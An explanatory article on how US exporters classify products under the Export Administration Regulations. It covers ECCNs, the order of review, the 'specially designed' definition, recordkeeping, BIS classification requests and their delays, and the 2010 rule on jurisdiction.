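# Self-classification and Commerce classification requests in US export control

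## What export classification decides, and who decides it

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave a country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of commercial goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a shipment needs a licence depends partly on what the product is, as identified by a code from an official list. Classification means choosing that code. The exporter normally chooses it (self-classification), and most exports go ahead without an official approving the choice first. An exporter that wants an official answer can send BIS a classification request, but usually does not have to.

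This arrangement covers products as different as shotgun parts and marine engines. Since October 2022, when BIS began restricting advanced computing chips, the arrangement has also covered the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence.

### The control list and its codes

The Commerce Control List describes the products, software and technology that BIS controls. The *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, the part of the EAR that explains the list, divides it into ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, and each category into the same five groups: equipment and components, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. Each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The ECCN for advanced computing chips, 3A090, breaks down as follows.

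| Character | What it marks | Meaning in 3A090 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Category | Electronics |
| A | Group | Equipment, assemblies and components |
| 0 | Main reason for control | National security, the band for numbers 000 to 099 |
| 9 | Whether the United States controls the item alone or with partner countries | Probably alone, by analogy with other entries |
| 0 | Serial number | Separates the entry from its neighbours |

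The reading of the 9 in 3A090 is based on BIS's example for a different entry, 2A290, where a 9 in the same place marks a control that the United States imposes for its own purposes. The numbering is only a rough guide, so an exporter has to read the entry itself. The number 3A090 places the entry among the national security controls, but its text in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists regional stability and anti-terrorism as the reasons for control.

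The entry has a heading, a section on licence requirements, a section on licence exceptions (standing permissions that replace a licence when an exporter meets their conditions) and a list of the items controlled. The heading of 3A090 is "Integrated circuits as follows". A heading that refers to the list in this way covers only the items on it, so the entry doesn't cover every integrated circuit, such as the chip in a washing machine. Paragraph .a of 3A090 covers the most powerful chips, chiefly those with a "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed, of 4,800 or more. Paragraph .b covers a band below that, and paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside such processors. An exporter needs to know the paragraph as well as the five-character entry number, because BIS sets separate licence requirements for each paragraph. In the 2025 text, an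 exporter of .c memory needed a licence only for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. For .b chips, the requirement also covered two further country groups, with some exemptions.

An ECCN is unrelated to the tariff and statistical codes that customs forms require, and BIS's introductory guide, *Classify your item*, warns exporters not to confuse them.

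Most ordinary goods match no entry on the Commerce Control List. If the EAR apply to such an item, it is classified as EAR99, which BIS describes as a "basket" for whatever the list leaves out. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, says EAR99 items are generally low-technology consumer goods that need no licence in most situations. They include pellet rifles and paintball guns, according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the list. An EAR99 item is still subject to the EAR, and its exporter may need a licence if it is destined for an embargoed country, a prohibited buyer or a prohibited use. BIS can also move items out of EAR99, and it has a series of temporary entries, such as 0A521, for items it wants to control while it decides where they belong.

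### Four questions, of which classification is one

BIS sets out the order of reasoning for an exporter in a flow chart, which Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) reproduces. It comes down to four questions:

1. Is the item subject to the EAR?
2. Which ECCN, if any, describes it?
3. Does that ECCN require a licence for the country of destination?
4. Does a rule about the user, the use or the parties' conduct require a licence anyway?

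An exporter with the right Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) knows how the law classifies its product, but does not yet know whether it may ship it.

According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, goods leaving the United States and US-origin goods already abroad are subject to the EAR. The rules also cover foreign-made products that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, and certain products that foreign factories make directly from US technology, software or plant. This last rule matters a good deal for chips, because foundries outside the United States make many of them with American technology. The EAR do not cover items that fall exclusively under another federal agency, or publicly available software and technology, except for some encryption software and files used to make firearms.

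Once the exporter has an ECCN, it usually turns to the Commerce Country Chart, a grid with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An X in the cell means that the shipment needs a licence. BIS gives the example of an exporter that wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad under a fictional entry, 2A000, which lists national security and anti-terrorism controls. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but none under anti-terrorism, and one X is enough to require a licence. The exporter then looks for a licence exception. The exception for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit for this entry, so it does not apply. The entry also permits another exception, and the exporter must check whether the sale meets its conditions.

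Some entries state their own licence requirements instead of using the chart. For example, ECCN 0A503 covers stun guns, shock batons and electric cattle prods. Under the list on the eCFR in August 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send them to any country except Canada, regardless of what the buyer intends to do with them. The entry excludes equipment used to slaughter domestic animals, so an electric stunner for an abattoir is EAR99 if no other entry describes it. Because of this difference in classification, a US company needs a licence to ship a stun gun to a security firm in Germany but would ordinarily need none to ship an EAR99 abattoir stunner to a German slaughterhouse.

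For advanced chips, the buyer's identity and plans can affect whether an export needs a licence, even when the classification code and country stay the same. Suppose a US company wants to send chips classified under 3A090.a to Germany. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Since then, the destination-based licence requirement has covered Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as well as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion in those five countries for companies that have a US headquarters or parent. Germany is not among these destinations, and a German carmaker buying the chips for its own use would not normally trigger a licence requirement.

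If the buyer is instead the German subsidiary of a company headquartered in China, the exporter needs a licence. BIS restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), after exporters asked whether it still applied to subsidiaries outside the countries on the destination list. A sale to a German data-centre operator may also need a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the new control on remote access. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. That equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 threshold of 3A090.a. BIS exempts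 commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The ECCN is 3A090.a in all of these cases.

The line between rules about destinations and rules about users is partly arbitrary. BIS introduced the headquarters requirement in November 2023 as a control on end users, then moved it in January 2025 to the section containing the licence requirements for the chips. User rules can also depend on the ECCN. The remote-access control applies only to items in named entries, including 3A090, so an exporter that wrongly treats a chip as EAR99 will miss that control as well as the destination rule. For embargoed Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, however, the BIS instructions in force in May 2026 let an exporter skip the classification steps and go straight to the prohibitions, which also apply to EAR99 goods.

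A licence requirement can also change while the code stands still. In January 2025 the "AI Diffusion Rule" extended the requirement for 3A090.a chips to the whole world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew the worldwide requirement in November 2026. (The 2026 text speaks of "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", where earlier rules had "AI", because an executive order changed the official term. Elsewhere in the EAR, "SI" still stands for "Significant Items", an unrelated reason for control.)

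An item that needs a licence can still be exported if the licence is granted. In January 2026, BIS kept the licence requirement for selling certain chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, but moved applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the applicant met a set of conditions (BIS, 2026).

### Who decides

The exporter is responsible for the ECCN. BIS says exporters may classify their products without its help, though they should follow a prescribed order of review. An exporter that uses the wrong code still needs any licence the correct code requires, and it may face penalties. A reseller can ask the manufacturer for the ECCN, which BIS recommends as one way to start, but the duty to classify correctly stays with whoever exports the item, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.

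BIS classifies items on request. An exporter has a right to request the classification of its item, and the bureau must provide it. Requests are mandatory in a few cases, notably for exporters of some encryption products, who must submit one before they can use a particular licence exception. BIS stated in *The Jurisdictional Scope of Commodity Classification Determinations and Advisory Opinions* (2010) that no other agency can give an official answer about an ECCN.

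The State Department administers the arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which have their own list, the US Munitions List. An item that belongs exclusively on that list is not subject to the EAR and has no ECCN. The boundary between the two regimes can be fine. In the eCFR text of the control list, a detachable magazine for a semi-automatic rifle falls under ECCN 0A501.d if it holds 17 to 50 rounds and under 0A501.x if it holds 16 or fewer. For a magazine that holds more than 50, the control list refers to the Munitions List. An exporter can read both lists and decide which regime applies, just as it can choose its own ECCN. If it is unsure, it can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination, a formal decision on whether the arms rules cover the item.

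BIS cannot make that decision, which limits the value of its rulings. In 2010 it amended the EAR to make clear that neither a classification nor an advisory opinion (its written reading of the rules) counts as a government finding that an item is subject to the EAR. It also began printing a reminder of this on every classification it issued. A company could therefore hold an official letter classifying its product as EAR99 and still break the arms export rules by shipping it, if the product belonged on the Munitions List. Another provision complicates this somewhat by making BIS the only agency responsible for determining whether an item is subject to the EAR. The two texts are compatible if that provision concerns the reach of Commerce's own rules, such as the test for US content in a foreign product, and leaves the State Department to decide what the Munitions List covers. In practice,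 an exporter should settle jurisdiction before asking BIS for a code.

### Why the choice falls to the seller

The case for self-classification is mostly practical. Every product, program and piece of technology subject to the EAR has a classification, even if only EAR99. If BIS had to approve each one, a vast amount of trade that needs no licence would first have to go through the bureau. BIS limits each classification request to six items unless the applicant can justify more.

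Sellers also know their products better than officials do. BIS tells exporters that they need a technical understanding of an item to classify it, and for a chip or a piece of software, the people who designed it have that understanding. Officials still rely on the seller when BIS rules on a classification request. The applicant must supply the technical specifications and, where it can, recommend an ECCN and explain the choice. An official can catch a misreading of the list but may have no independent way to detect a false specification.

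Self-classification means the government does not check the code before the goods leave, when a check would be most useful. Sellers often have a commercial reason to prefer a code that needs no licence, and they control most of the facts that would show that code to be wrong. Two companies can also read the same entry differently and ship similar products under different codes without any official knowing. BIS no longer accepts this risk for some advanced chips. Under a note it added to 3A090 in January 2025, a foundry that makes such a chip to another company's design cannot rely on its customer's word alone that the chip falls below the limits.

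## How an exporter classifies its own product

An exporter that classifies its own product compares it with the control lists in a fixed order, which BIS added to the EAR in April 2013. The order matters because a product can fit more than one entry, and some entries take priority over others.

### The order of review

BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774—Commerce Control List Order of Review* starts with the US Munitions List. If that list does not describe the item, and the item is subject to the EAR, the exporter works through six steps:

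1. Look at the item's general characteristics to find the likely category, 0 to 9.
2. Find the product group within that category, A to E.
3. Check whether a "600 series" or 9x515 entry names the item. The 600 series covers military items that used to fall under the arms export rules. The 9x515 entries cover spacecraft, related items and some radiation-hardened microelectronic circuits with the same history.
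4. If none names it, check the catch-all paragraphs of those entries, which cover unnamed parts and components "specially designed" for the items in them.
5. If none of those applies, read the other entries in the product group from the beginning.
6. If no entry in any category describes the item, classify it as EAR99.

BIS also offers an online tool that follows this order, but the tool is for educational use, so its results are not official classifications.

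An item that fits both an ordinary entry and a 600 series or 9x515 entry goes under the latter. The supplement has no such rule for two ordinary entries, beyond the instruction to start at the beginning of the group, so the exporter has to check their wording to see which applies. For example, ECCN 2B996 covers dimensional inspection and measuring equipment only if 2B006 does not control it.

BIS dealt with a similar overlap in advanced computing, where some products belong under another entry, such as one for encryption, but also reach the performance limits for chips in 3A090 or computers in 4A090. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added .z paragraphs to nine ECCNs for such products. An encryption device under 5A002 that reaches those limits therefore stays in that ECCN and is classified as 5A002.z.

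If two entries still seem to fit and only one requires a licence, the exporter can apply for the licence or ask BIS for a ruling. An exporter that chose the more convenient code without a reason would struggle to defend that choice.

A product made of several items may need several codes. The BIS interpretations reproduced on CustomsMobile, a trade regulation site, cover a machine tool sold with a numerical control unit. The exporter classifies the two separately on a licence application, but if either one needs a licence, the whole system does.

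### Matching a product to an entry

Many entries consist of measurable limits, and an item usually has to meet all of them. In early 2026, ECCN 9A012.a.1 covered certain drones designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's direct sight. Mondaq's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports* gives the other two conditions: a maximum endurance of at least 30 minutes but less than an hour, and a design that allows take-off and stable flight in gusts of 25 knots or more. The entry would not have covered a survey drone with 40 minutes' endurance that was designed for gusts of no more than 20 knots. If the product brochure gave the endurance but not the wind limit, the exporter would have had to ask the engineers for the design figure.

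The exporter also has to check the definitions in part 772 of the EAR, because ordinary words can have special meanings there. BIS treats an item as "space-qualified" if its maker designed or manufactured it to work more than 100 km above the Earth, or if it passed tests for such use. A successful test of one unit does not qualify the untested units from the same production run, so two apparently identical components can have different classifications.

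### What "specially designed" means

Some entries control a part because of the product it is for. They do this with the term "specially designed", whose current definition took effect in October 2013, according to BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014). The definition has two "catch" paragraphs and six "release" paragraphs. Under the catch paragraphs, an item is specially designed if either of these is true:

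- **(a)(1)** Its developers gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for its meeting or surpassing what the relevant entry specifies, whether that is a level of performance, a characteristic or a function.
- **(a)(2)** It is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a product that the Commerce Control List or the Munitions List describes.

BIS illustrates the (a)(1) test with a garage door opener. ECCN 1A007 covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener sends an encoded signal that could in principle trigger a charge, but it is not specially designed to do so, because its range is short and its encoding is less advanced than such equipment usually needs. A device would be specially designed for that purpose if its developers gave it a longer range, encoding to prevent interference and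 signals specific to blasting caps.

Paragraph (a)(2) is much broader, since almost any part of a listed product is "for use in" it. The releases narrow the definition by excluding any item that meets at least one of them, but they apply only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software.

| Release | When it applies |
|---|---|
| (b)(1) | A commodity jurisdiction determination, or a BIS classification that other agencies cleared, has already placed the part under EAR99 or an ECCN paragraph that does not use "specially designed" |
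| (b)(2) | The part is a fastener, washer, spacer, insulator, grommet, bushing, spring, wire or solder, whatever its form or fit |
| (b)(3) | The part matches one used in a product that is or was in production and that is either unenumerated or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. Function and performance must be the same, and form and fit the same or "equivalent" |
| (b)(4) | The developer knew that the part was for use both in products under an ECCN and in products that are unenumerated or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons |
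| (b)(5) | The developer made a general-purpose part, with no particular product or type of product in mind |
| (b)(6) | The developer knew that the part was for use in both EAR99 products and products controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or in EAR99 products alone |

A list "enumerates" a product if it covers the product outside a catch-all paragraph. On the Commerce Control List, the product must also be controlled for more than anti-terrorism reasons. A few entries use "specially designed" to exclude items instead of controlling them, and for those the exporter applies only the catch paragraphs of the term's definition.

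ECCN 9A610.x is a catch-all for parts specially designed for military aircraft. A bolt made for such an aircraft meets (a)(2) because it is a part for use in one, but (b)(2) releases it because it is a fastener, regardless of its material or purpose. The exporter then checks the ordinary entries and, if none describes the bolt, classifies it as EAR99. BIS notes in its guidance on parts that the releases have no effect on an entry that does not use the term "specially designed". ECCN 1A005.b, for instance, names certain hard body armour plates, so their exporter cannot use a release to avoid the entry, even though the plates are usually "parts".

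A fuel pump can be harder to classify. In an example from BIS, a company adapts a pump for a military aircraft. The original pump is used in an aircraft that is in production and controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. If the company changes the pump only to make it fit, the new version is equivalent and (b)(3) releases it. If the company also uses stronger materials so the pump can work at a higher pressure, the new version is not equivalent.

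Now suppose the military aircraft has room only for a pump with a thinner housing. The company switches to a stronger alloy so the thinner housing can withstand the old pressure, and leaves the rated pressure and fuel flow unchanged. It can argue that it changed the form solely for fit, since BIS counts material as part of a commodity's form. But BIS's measures of performance also include durability, reliability and pressure. If tests show that the new housing lasts longer or can take more pressure, an official might conclude that performance has changed, and BIS's two examples do not settle the question.

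The development-based releases would not apply, because the company developed the new version only for a military aircraft. The company could ask BIS to confirm, with the agreement of the State and Defense Departments, that the changes are insignificant. Until it had an answer, the cautious classification would be 9A610.x.

A part released from the 600 series may still be specially designed under an ordinary entry, so the exporter may have to apply the definition again, even for a part as simple as a gasket. ECCN 9A990, which BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, covers certain tractors and parts specially designed for them. A gasket used only in those tractors does not qualify for the (b)(3) release, but it would if it were also used in EAR99 pick-up trucks that are in production.

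### The classification file

To use the releases in (b)(4), (b)(5) or (b)(6) of the definition, an exporter must have documents from the time of development that establish what the developer intended. BIS gives concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations and contracts as examples. A reseller that bought an old component and has no access to the maker's files will have difficulty meeting this requirement. It may still be able to use (b)(3), which depends on where the part is used, not on why it was developed.

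For other products, a careful exporter keeps the data sheet, with its version number, and the text of the entry as it stood on the day of the decision. In a short memorandum, the company should compare each technical limit with the product's figure, list the entries it rejected and why, and record any doubts. The engineer who supplied the figures should sign and date the memorandum. If an official later asks how the company chose the code, a file that contains only the code will not help much.

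*Part 762*, the recordkeeping section of BIS's EAR, requires exporters to keep the memoranda, notes, correspondence and official classification results they make or receive, but it does not require them to write a classification memorandum. A company that replaces its originals with digital copies needs a system that preserves the first image and records who made any later change and when.

An exporter must keep its classification records for five years from the latest of the export, any known re-export, transfer or diversion, and the end of the transaction. If a company classifies a product in 2024 and makes its last shipment in June 2026, it should keep the file until at least June 2031. A 2026 BIS notice on Bureauify, a site that republishes government notices, links the five years to the statute of limitations and the need to preserve evidence. If an agency has asked for a record, the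 exporter must keep it beyond that period unless the agency agrees in writing to its disposal.

### Declaring the code

The exporter or its agent reports most physical exports through the government's Automated Export System. The filing, called Electronic Export Information, includes the goods' description, value and licence authority, and sometimes the ECCN. BIS's *Part 758*, in its October 2025 text, generally requires a filing when goods under a single tariff or statistical code are worth more than $2,500. The exporter must file whatever the value for exports that need a licence application and, with a limited exemption, for items on the Commerce Control List going to China, Russia or Venezuela.

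Exporters must report the ECCN when they ship under a licence or, apart from a narrow set of temporary imports, under a licence exception. If no licence is required, they must still report it for items controlled for any reason beyond anti-terrorism. For China, Russia and Venezuela, they must report it whatever the reason for control. For other destinations, an exporter that wrongly places a product under an anti-terrorism-only entry and ships it without a licence may not have to report an ECCN. An official checking the filing would then have to spot the mistake from the product description.

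BIS requires more information for advanced computing products. For an item under a .z paragraph, the filer must start the description with ".z". The commercial invoice must show the ECCN for products under 3A090, 4A090 and the .z paragraphs, and for 3A090 it must also identify paragraph .a, .b or .c. Buyers can therefore see the classification, but they may have to rely on the seller's information to check it. Enforcement officers can inspect a shipment and, if they cannot properly identify an item, send a sample for laboratory analysis.

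The filing is a statement to the government, and a false one may violate the EAR. Whoever transmits the filing is responsible for its accuracy, except to the extent that they can show they reasonably relied on information from others.

### When to classify again

A company should review its classification when it changes the product. Under a note to the definition of technology, BIS treats a modified design as a new item, but not every improvement changes the ECCN. If a company makes a product already in production more reliable or cheaper to build, the product remains "in production" under (b)(3). A new model with a different basic performance or capability is "in development" until it enters production.

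Combining components can also change the classification, so an exporter that classifies only the separate parts may miss the code that applies to the combined product. According to the interpretations on CustomsMobile, a computer fitted with motion control boards for machine tools may fall under ECCN 2B001.a, even if the computer alone needs no licence under the computer category and the boards alone are not controlled under 2B001.b.

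A product's classification can change when BIS revises the control list, even if the product stays the same. On 14 August 2026, BIS removed the wind-gust condition from its drone controls and raised the national security threshold for certain drones from 30 minutes' endurance to three hours (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones*, 2026). A company that failed to review its classification of a drone with 40 minutes' endurance might have kept applying for licences it no longer needed. When BIS expanded its controls under 3A090 in October 2023, a chip company that kept using its old classification could have shipped a newly controlled product without a licence.

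If a review shows that earlier shipments lacked the necessary authorisation, the exporter needs to do more than correct the code for future sales. Licensing guidance hosted by Kansas State University recommends notifying the company's management and considering a voluntary self-disclosure to BIS.

### Using the manufacturer's code

Many exporters sell products they did not design and ask the manufacturer for the code. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, prefers a vendor's classification to its own for commercial technology because the vendor typically knows the product best, and it gives staff a model email for requesting the ECCN. BIS maintains a table of companies that have volunteered classification information for others to use, but it tells exporters to check any code against the current list. BIS's *What is an ECCN?*, an earlier version of this guidance, told them to review the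 code "to be sure you are in agreement". This requires more than confirming that the number still exists, since an exporter cannot really agree with a classification without comparing the product with the entry.

Nvidia, which designs many of the chips used for artificial intelligence, has a lookup page that gives the ECCN it applies to each product. Where relevant, the page also shows whether the product is eligible for the encryption licence exception and gives any official BIS ruling, which carries more weight than the company's own decision. Nvidia provides this information without any warranty and may change it without notice. It disclaims liability for losses from relying on the page and makes the user responsible for legal compliance.

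Relying on such a page only partly protects a reseller. If the ECCN is wrong, the disclaimer makes it harder to recover losses from Nvidia, unless the reseller has negotiated better terms in its purchase contract. Against the government, the reseller can argue that it "reasonably relied" on Nvidia when it filed its export information, but that defence concerns the accuracy of the filing and does not authorise an export that needed a licence. BIS's rules require the exporter to determine whether it needs a licence, and delegating the work does not in itself relieve it of responsibility. BIS's *Exporter's Responsibility*, an archived page, makes the same point about shipments marked "No License Required".

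The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Navigating EAR Export Control Classification* says there are no penalties "per se" for getting the ECCN wrong. An error may be harmless, for instance when neither the right code nor the wrong one requires a licence. But a wrong code in an export filing is a false statement, which may itself be a violation.

How reasonable the reliance was depends on what the reseller did and knew. The reseller would have a fairly good case if it looked up the exact part number shortly before shipment, saved the result, checked the entry against the data sheet and sold the product unmodified. Its case would be much weaker if it used a two-year-old spreadsheet, or if the published specifications plainly conflicted with the code. A graphics card's code does not settle the classification of a server that the reseller builds around it.

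### Honest doubt, carelessness and deceit

BIS's classification guidance includes no estimate of how often companies choose the wrong code. The error rate would be hard to measure because exporters do not send most of their classifications to the bureau, and enforcement cases include only mistakes that officials found or companies disclosed.

Export filings that look the same can contain a wrong code because of very different conduct. One exporter of the pump with the thinner housing might have tested the housing, recorded the arguments on both sides and concluded in good faith that the change was solely for fit. Another might have copied the old pump's ECCN without asking whether anyone had changed the material. A third might have known from its engineers that the stronger housing was meant to raise the pressure, and removed that fact from the file to avoid applying for a licence. If the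 pump belonged under 9A610.x and the destination required a licence, all three needed one whatever their state of mind, although fault can affect the punishment.

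## Asking Commerce for a classification

An exporter that still cannot decide between two codes after reading the control list carefully can ask BIS to classify the item. Section 748.3 of the EAR sets out the procedure. BIS answers with either EAR99 or an ECCN, including the paragraph or subparagraph if the entry has them.

### Filing a request

Applicants request a classification through SNAP-R, the online system exporters also use to apply for licences. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a November rule on another subject, gives an estimate of 29.7 minutes to complete the system's application form. That can hardly include the engineering work behind a difficult request.

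The applicant describes the item and recommends an ECCN in Block 22 of the form, then explains the recommendation in Block 24 by comparing the item with the technical limits in the ECCN's entry. An applicant that cannot recommend an ECCN must explain the ambiguity or gap that prevented it. The applicant attaches the technical papers as PDFs.

Suppose a company is unsure whether its machine for measuring the dimensions of metal parts belongs under 2B006 or 2B996. Its request should give the machine's measuring error in the terms that 2B006 uses, so that an official can compare the machine with that entry. A brochure calling the machine "ultra-precise" would not be enough. BIS warns in its filing guidelines that sales literature does not replace the technical figures, and that it cannot complete a classification without every relevant one. If a figure is missing, officials ask for it, which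 delays the request.

Under the guidelines, an applicant asking about technology, such as production drawings, should also describe the hardware it is for, because most technology entries depend on the hardware. For a foreign-made product, the applicant must show why the item is subject to the EAR, for instance because of its US content. Each product needs its own entry on the form, up to the limit of six, so that the official can match each answer to a model number. BIS does not classify any further items unless it has agreed to do so in writing.

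BIS gives each classification a number from its Commodity Classification Automated Tracking System (CCATS). The number begins with "G", and applicants should cite it in any later request for a related product. Exporters often call the ruling itself "a CCATS".

### How long an answer takes

Section 750.2 of the EAR, *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions*, gives BIS 14 calendar days from receipt to answer a classification request. BIS has routinely missed this deadline for more than 20 years. In *Export Controls* (2002), Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), examined four years of requests and found that Commerce had completed only 13% of them on time. More recent figures are in BIS's *FY 2022 Annual Report* and *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*.

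| Fiscal year | Requests completed | Encryption requests among them | Time to answer a request | Average time to process a licence application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | 12,457 over four years | Not given | 39 days (median) | Not given |
| 2022 | 3,319 | 924 | 141 days (average) | 37 days |
| 2023 | 3,700 | 1,100 | 201 days (average) | 38 days |

The early figure is a median and the later ones are averages, which a few very old cases can raise, so the table cannot show exactly how much slower BIS became. The 2023 average was still more than 14 times the legal limit. It was also about five times the average for a licence application, even though other departments often have to review those.

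BIS completed 3,321 requests in fiscal year 2001 and almost exactly the same number in 2022, so volume does not explain the delay. The requests may have become harder, but the explanations that Commerce officials gave GAO in 2002 probably still matter. The officials said they were short of staff and put licence applications first, because exporters need licences to fill orders. They also estimated that about 80% of classification requests required extra research, which they blamed on applicants leaving out technical specifications.

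The same officials also had to supply information for enforcement cases. In fiscal year 2023, BIS completed 1,476 licence determinations for its own enforcement office and 1,935 for the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. For each one, a licensing officer works out the correct classification of an item in a suspected violation and whether the item needed a licence. The total of 3,411 was close to the number of classification requests from exporters.

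BIS has gained staff since then, but mostly for other tasks. GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024. The bureau used its largest recent budget increases mainly for controls on Russia and for a new office that protects the supply chain for information and communications technology. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) would add 226 positions in export enforcement and 19 for specialised engineers in the division that handles licensing.

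Classification statistics are missing from the main account of the year in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, which puts the average time for a licence application at 62 days in calendar year 2025. Most reports of delay since then also concern licences:

- In February 2025, lawyers and freight agents described an apparent freeze on licensing during a policy review, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025).
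- Licences for chip exports, including exports to US allies, took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.
- In an April 2026 survey of technology exporters, 33% reported waits of more than 300 days. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the results in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.
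- In July 2026 the senior minority member of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked Commerce to explain reports that BIS had stopped issuing licences on time.

The survey and BIS's average can both be accurate, since routine applications may go through quickly while contested ones wait for most of a year. Neither figure measures the wait for a classification, but the same licensing officers handle both licences and classifications and have traditionally given priority to licences, so classification requests are unlikely to have moved faster. BIS put classification requests and encryption reviews on hold during one government shutdown, according to FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog*, and another shutdown lasted 43 days in late 2025.

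The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has proposed that BIS test language models on commodity classification. Its *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* describes a small trial in which Claude Opus 4.8 could look up the regulations. The model combined the control list with the EAR's definitions and identified an Nvidia accelerator board from a picture alone. IAPS called the results promising but preliminary, because the item descriptions were short and sometimes contained hints. Real requests tend to concern unusual or ambiguous products. IAPS also argues that verifying a classification takes an official as much effort as making one, so a model would save labour only if it were at least as reliable as a licensing officer.

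### What a ruling settles

A CCATS ruling is the government's official answer on which ECCN, if any, describes an item. An exporter that described its product accurately can use the classification in its filings, show the ruling to customers and cite it if an enforcement officer later favours a different classification.

The ruling covers only the item described in the request. If the company in the earlier example obtained a ruling for its measuring machine and then fitted a more accurate probe, the ruling would not cover the new version. The ruling also would not protect the company if the original request had overstated the measuring error, because BIS would have classified a less accurate machine than the real one. A deliberate misstatement could itself be a violation.

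A ruling can also go out of date, because BIS compares the item with the control list in force at the time. If BIS had classified an encryption processor under 5A992 in 2021, its maker would have had to check the classification again in 2023, when BIS added the .z paragraph for high-performance products to that entry.

An exporter that wants BIS's view on a named buyer, use or destination needs an advisory opinion, which has its own procedure.

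An applicant that disagrees with a ruling can send BIS a new request with better evidence, or it can appeal. Part 756 of the EAR lets anyone "directly and adversely affected" by most kinds of administrative action appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, normally within 45 days. Part 756 does not exclude classifications. Challenging a ruling in court is much harder because Congress exempted BIS's export control decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review of federal agencies.

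### Why a ruling does not settle jurisdiction

Under a 2010 rule, a BIS ruling is not evidence that Commerce has jurisdiction. The rule followed years of dispute over classifications that Commerce had made on its own.

In the 1990s Commerce issued a classification for missile technology that belonged under State's control. The technology then went to China, and GAO says the transfer harmed US national security. In 1996 the president's National Security Council issued guidance that Commerce should refer a classification request to State and Defense if the item had been designed or modified for a military application, or derived from one that had been.

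Commerce referred only 40 of the 12,457 requests it completed in fiscal years 1998 to 2001. The three departments agreed that 12 of these involved items under State's control and nine involved items under Commerce's. Another 18 needed a formal jurisdiction review, and one applicant withdrew. The departments therefore confirmed Commerce's authority in fewer than a quarter of the requests it had doubts about.

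GAO found another 253 requests that appeared to meet Commerce's own criteria for referral. In 212 of these cases, Commerce had refused to classify the item because State controlled it or needed to review it, and had told the company but not State. Several of those companies then failed to register with State as makers of defence items, though the law required it. In the other 41 cases, Commerce issued a classification, mostly for items in categories that appeared on both control lists.

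GAO found errors among the classifications that Commerce had made alone. One company had received Commerce codes for equipment that could analyse data from missile flight tests. The mistake was discovered when the company applied for export licences and Defense officials questioned Commerce's authority. Another company held a classification that let it ship explosive detection devices to most countries without a licence. A competitor was losing sales because it exported the same devices under State licences, which took longer. It complained to State, which ruled that the devices fell under State's control.

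The explosive detector case points to a wider problem. About two-thirds of Commerce's classifications in those years were for items that needed no licence for most destinations. If Commerce wrongly classified a military item this way, the exporter might never apply for a licence, and State and Defense would have no occasion to notice the error.

Commerce rejected GAO's findings. It denied misclassifying State-controlled items and argued that its staff had enough experience to decide which requests to refer, and that more referrals would slow its answers further. GAO examined only 34 of the 12,417 unreferred requests in detail, so its evidence does not show how often Commerce was wrong. But Commerce's denial is hard to accept for the explosive detectors, because State, which had the legal authority to decide, concluded that they were State-controlled.

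A senior State official told GAO that State might find it difficult to punish a company for exporting an arms item if it had relied on a Commerce ruling, because the government had directed the company to the Commerce system.

The 2010 rule weakens that defence. BIS presented the rule as a clarification of a "long-standing principle" and did not mention GAO's report. It applied the principle to existing rulings as well as new ones. BIS reasoned that the arms export rules provide for jurisdiction determinations and the EAR do not, so a classification can only show where an item belongs on the Commerce Control List if the item is subject to the EAR.

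Section 750.2, an older provision, does not fit this reasoning well. It still says that BIS's answer will tell the applicant "whether or not the item is subject to" the EAR. BIS last amended that section in 2007 and probably overlooked the conflict when it adopted the new rule in 2010. An exporter would be unwise to rely on the older wording, since the newer rule addresses the point directly.

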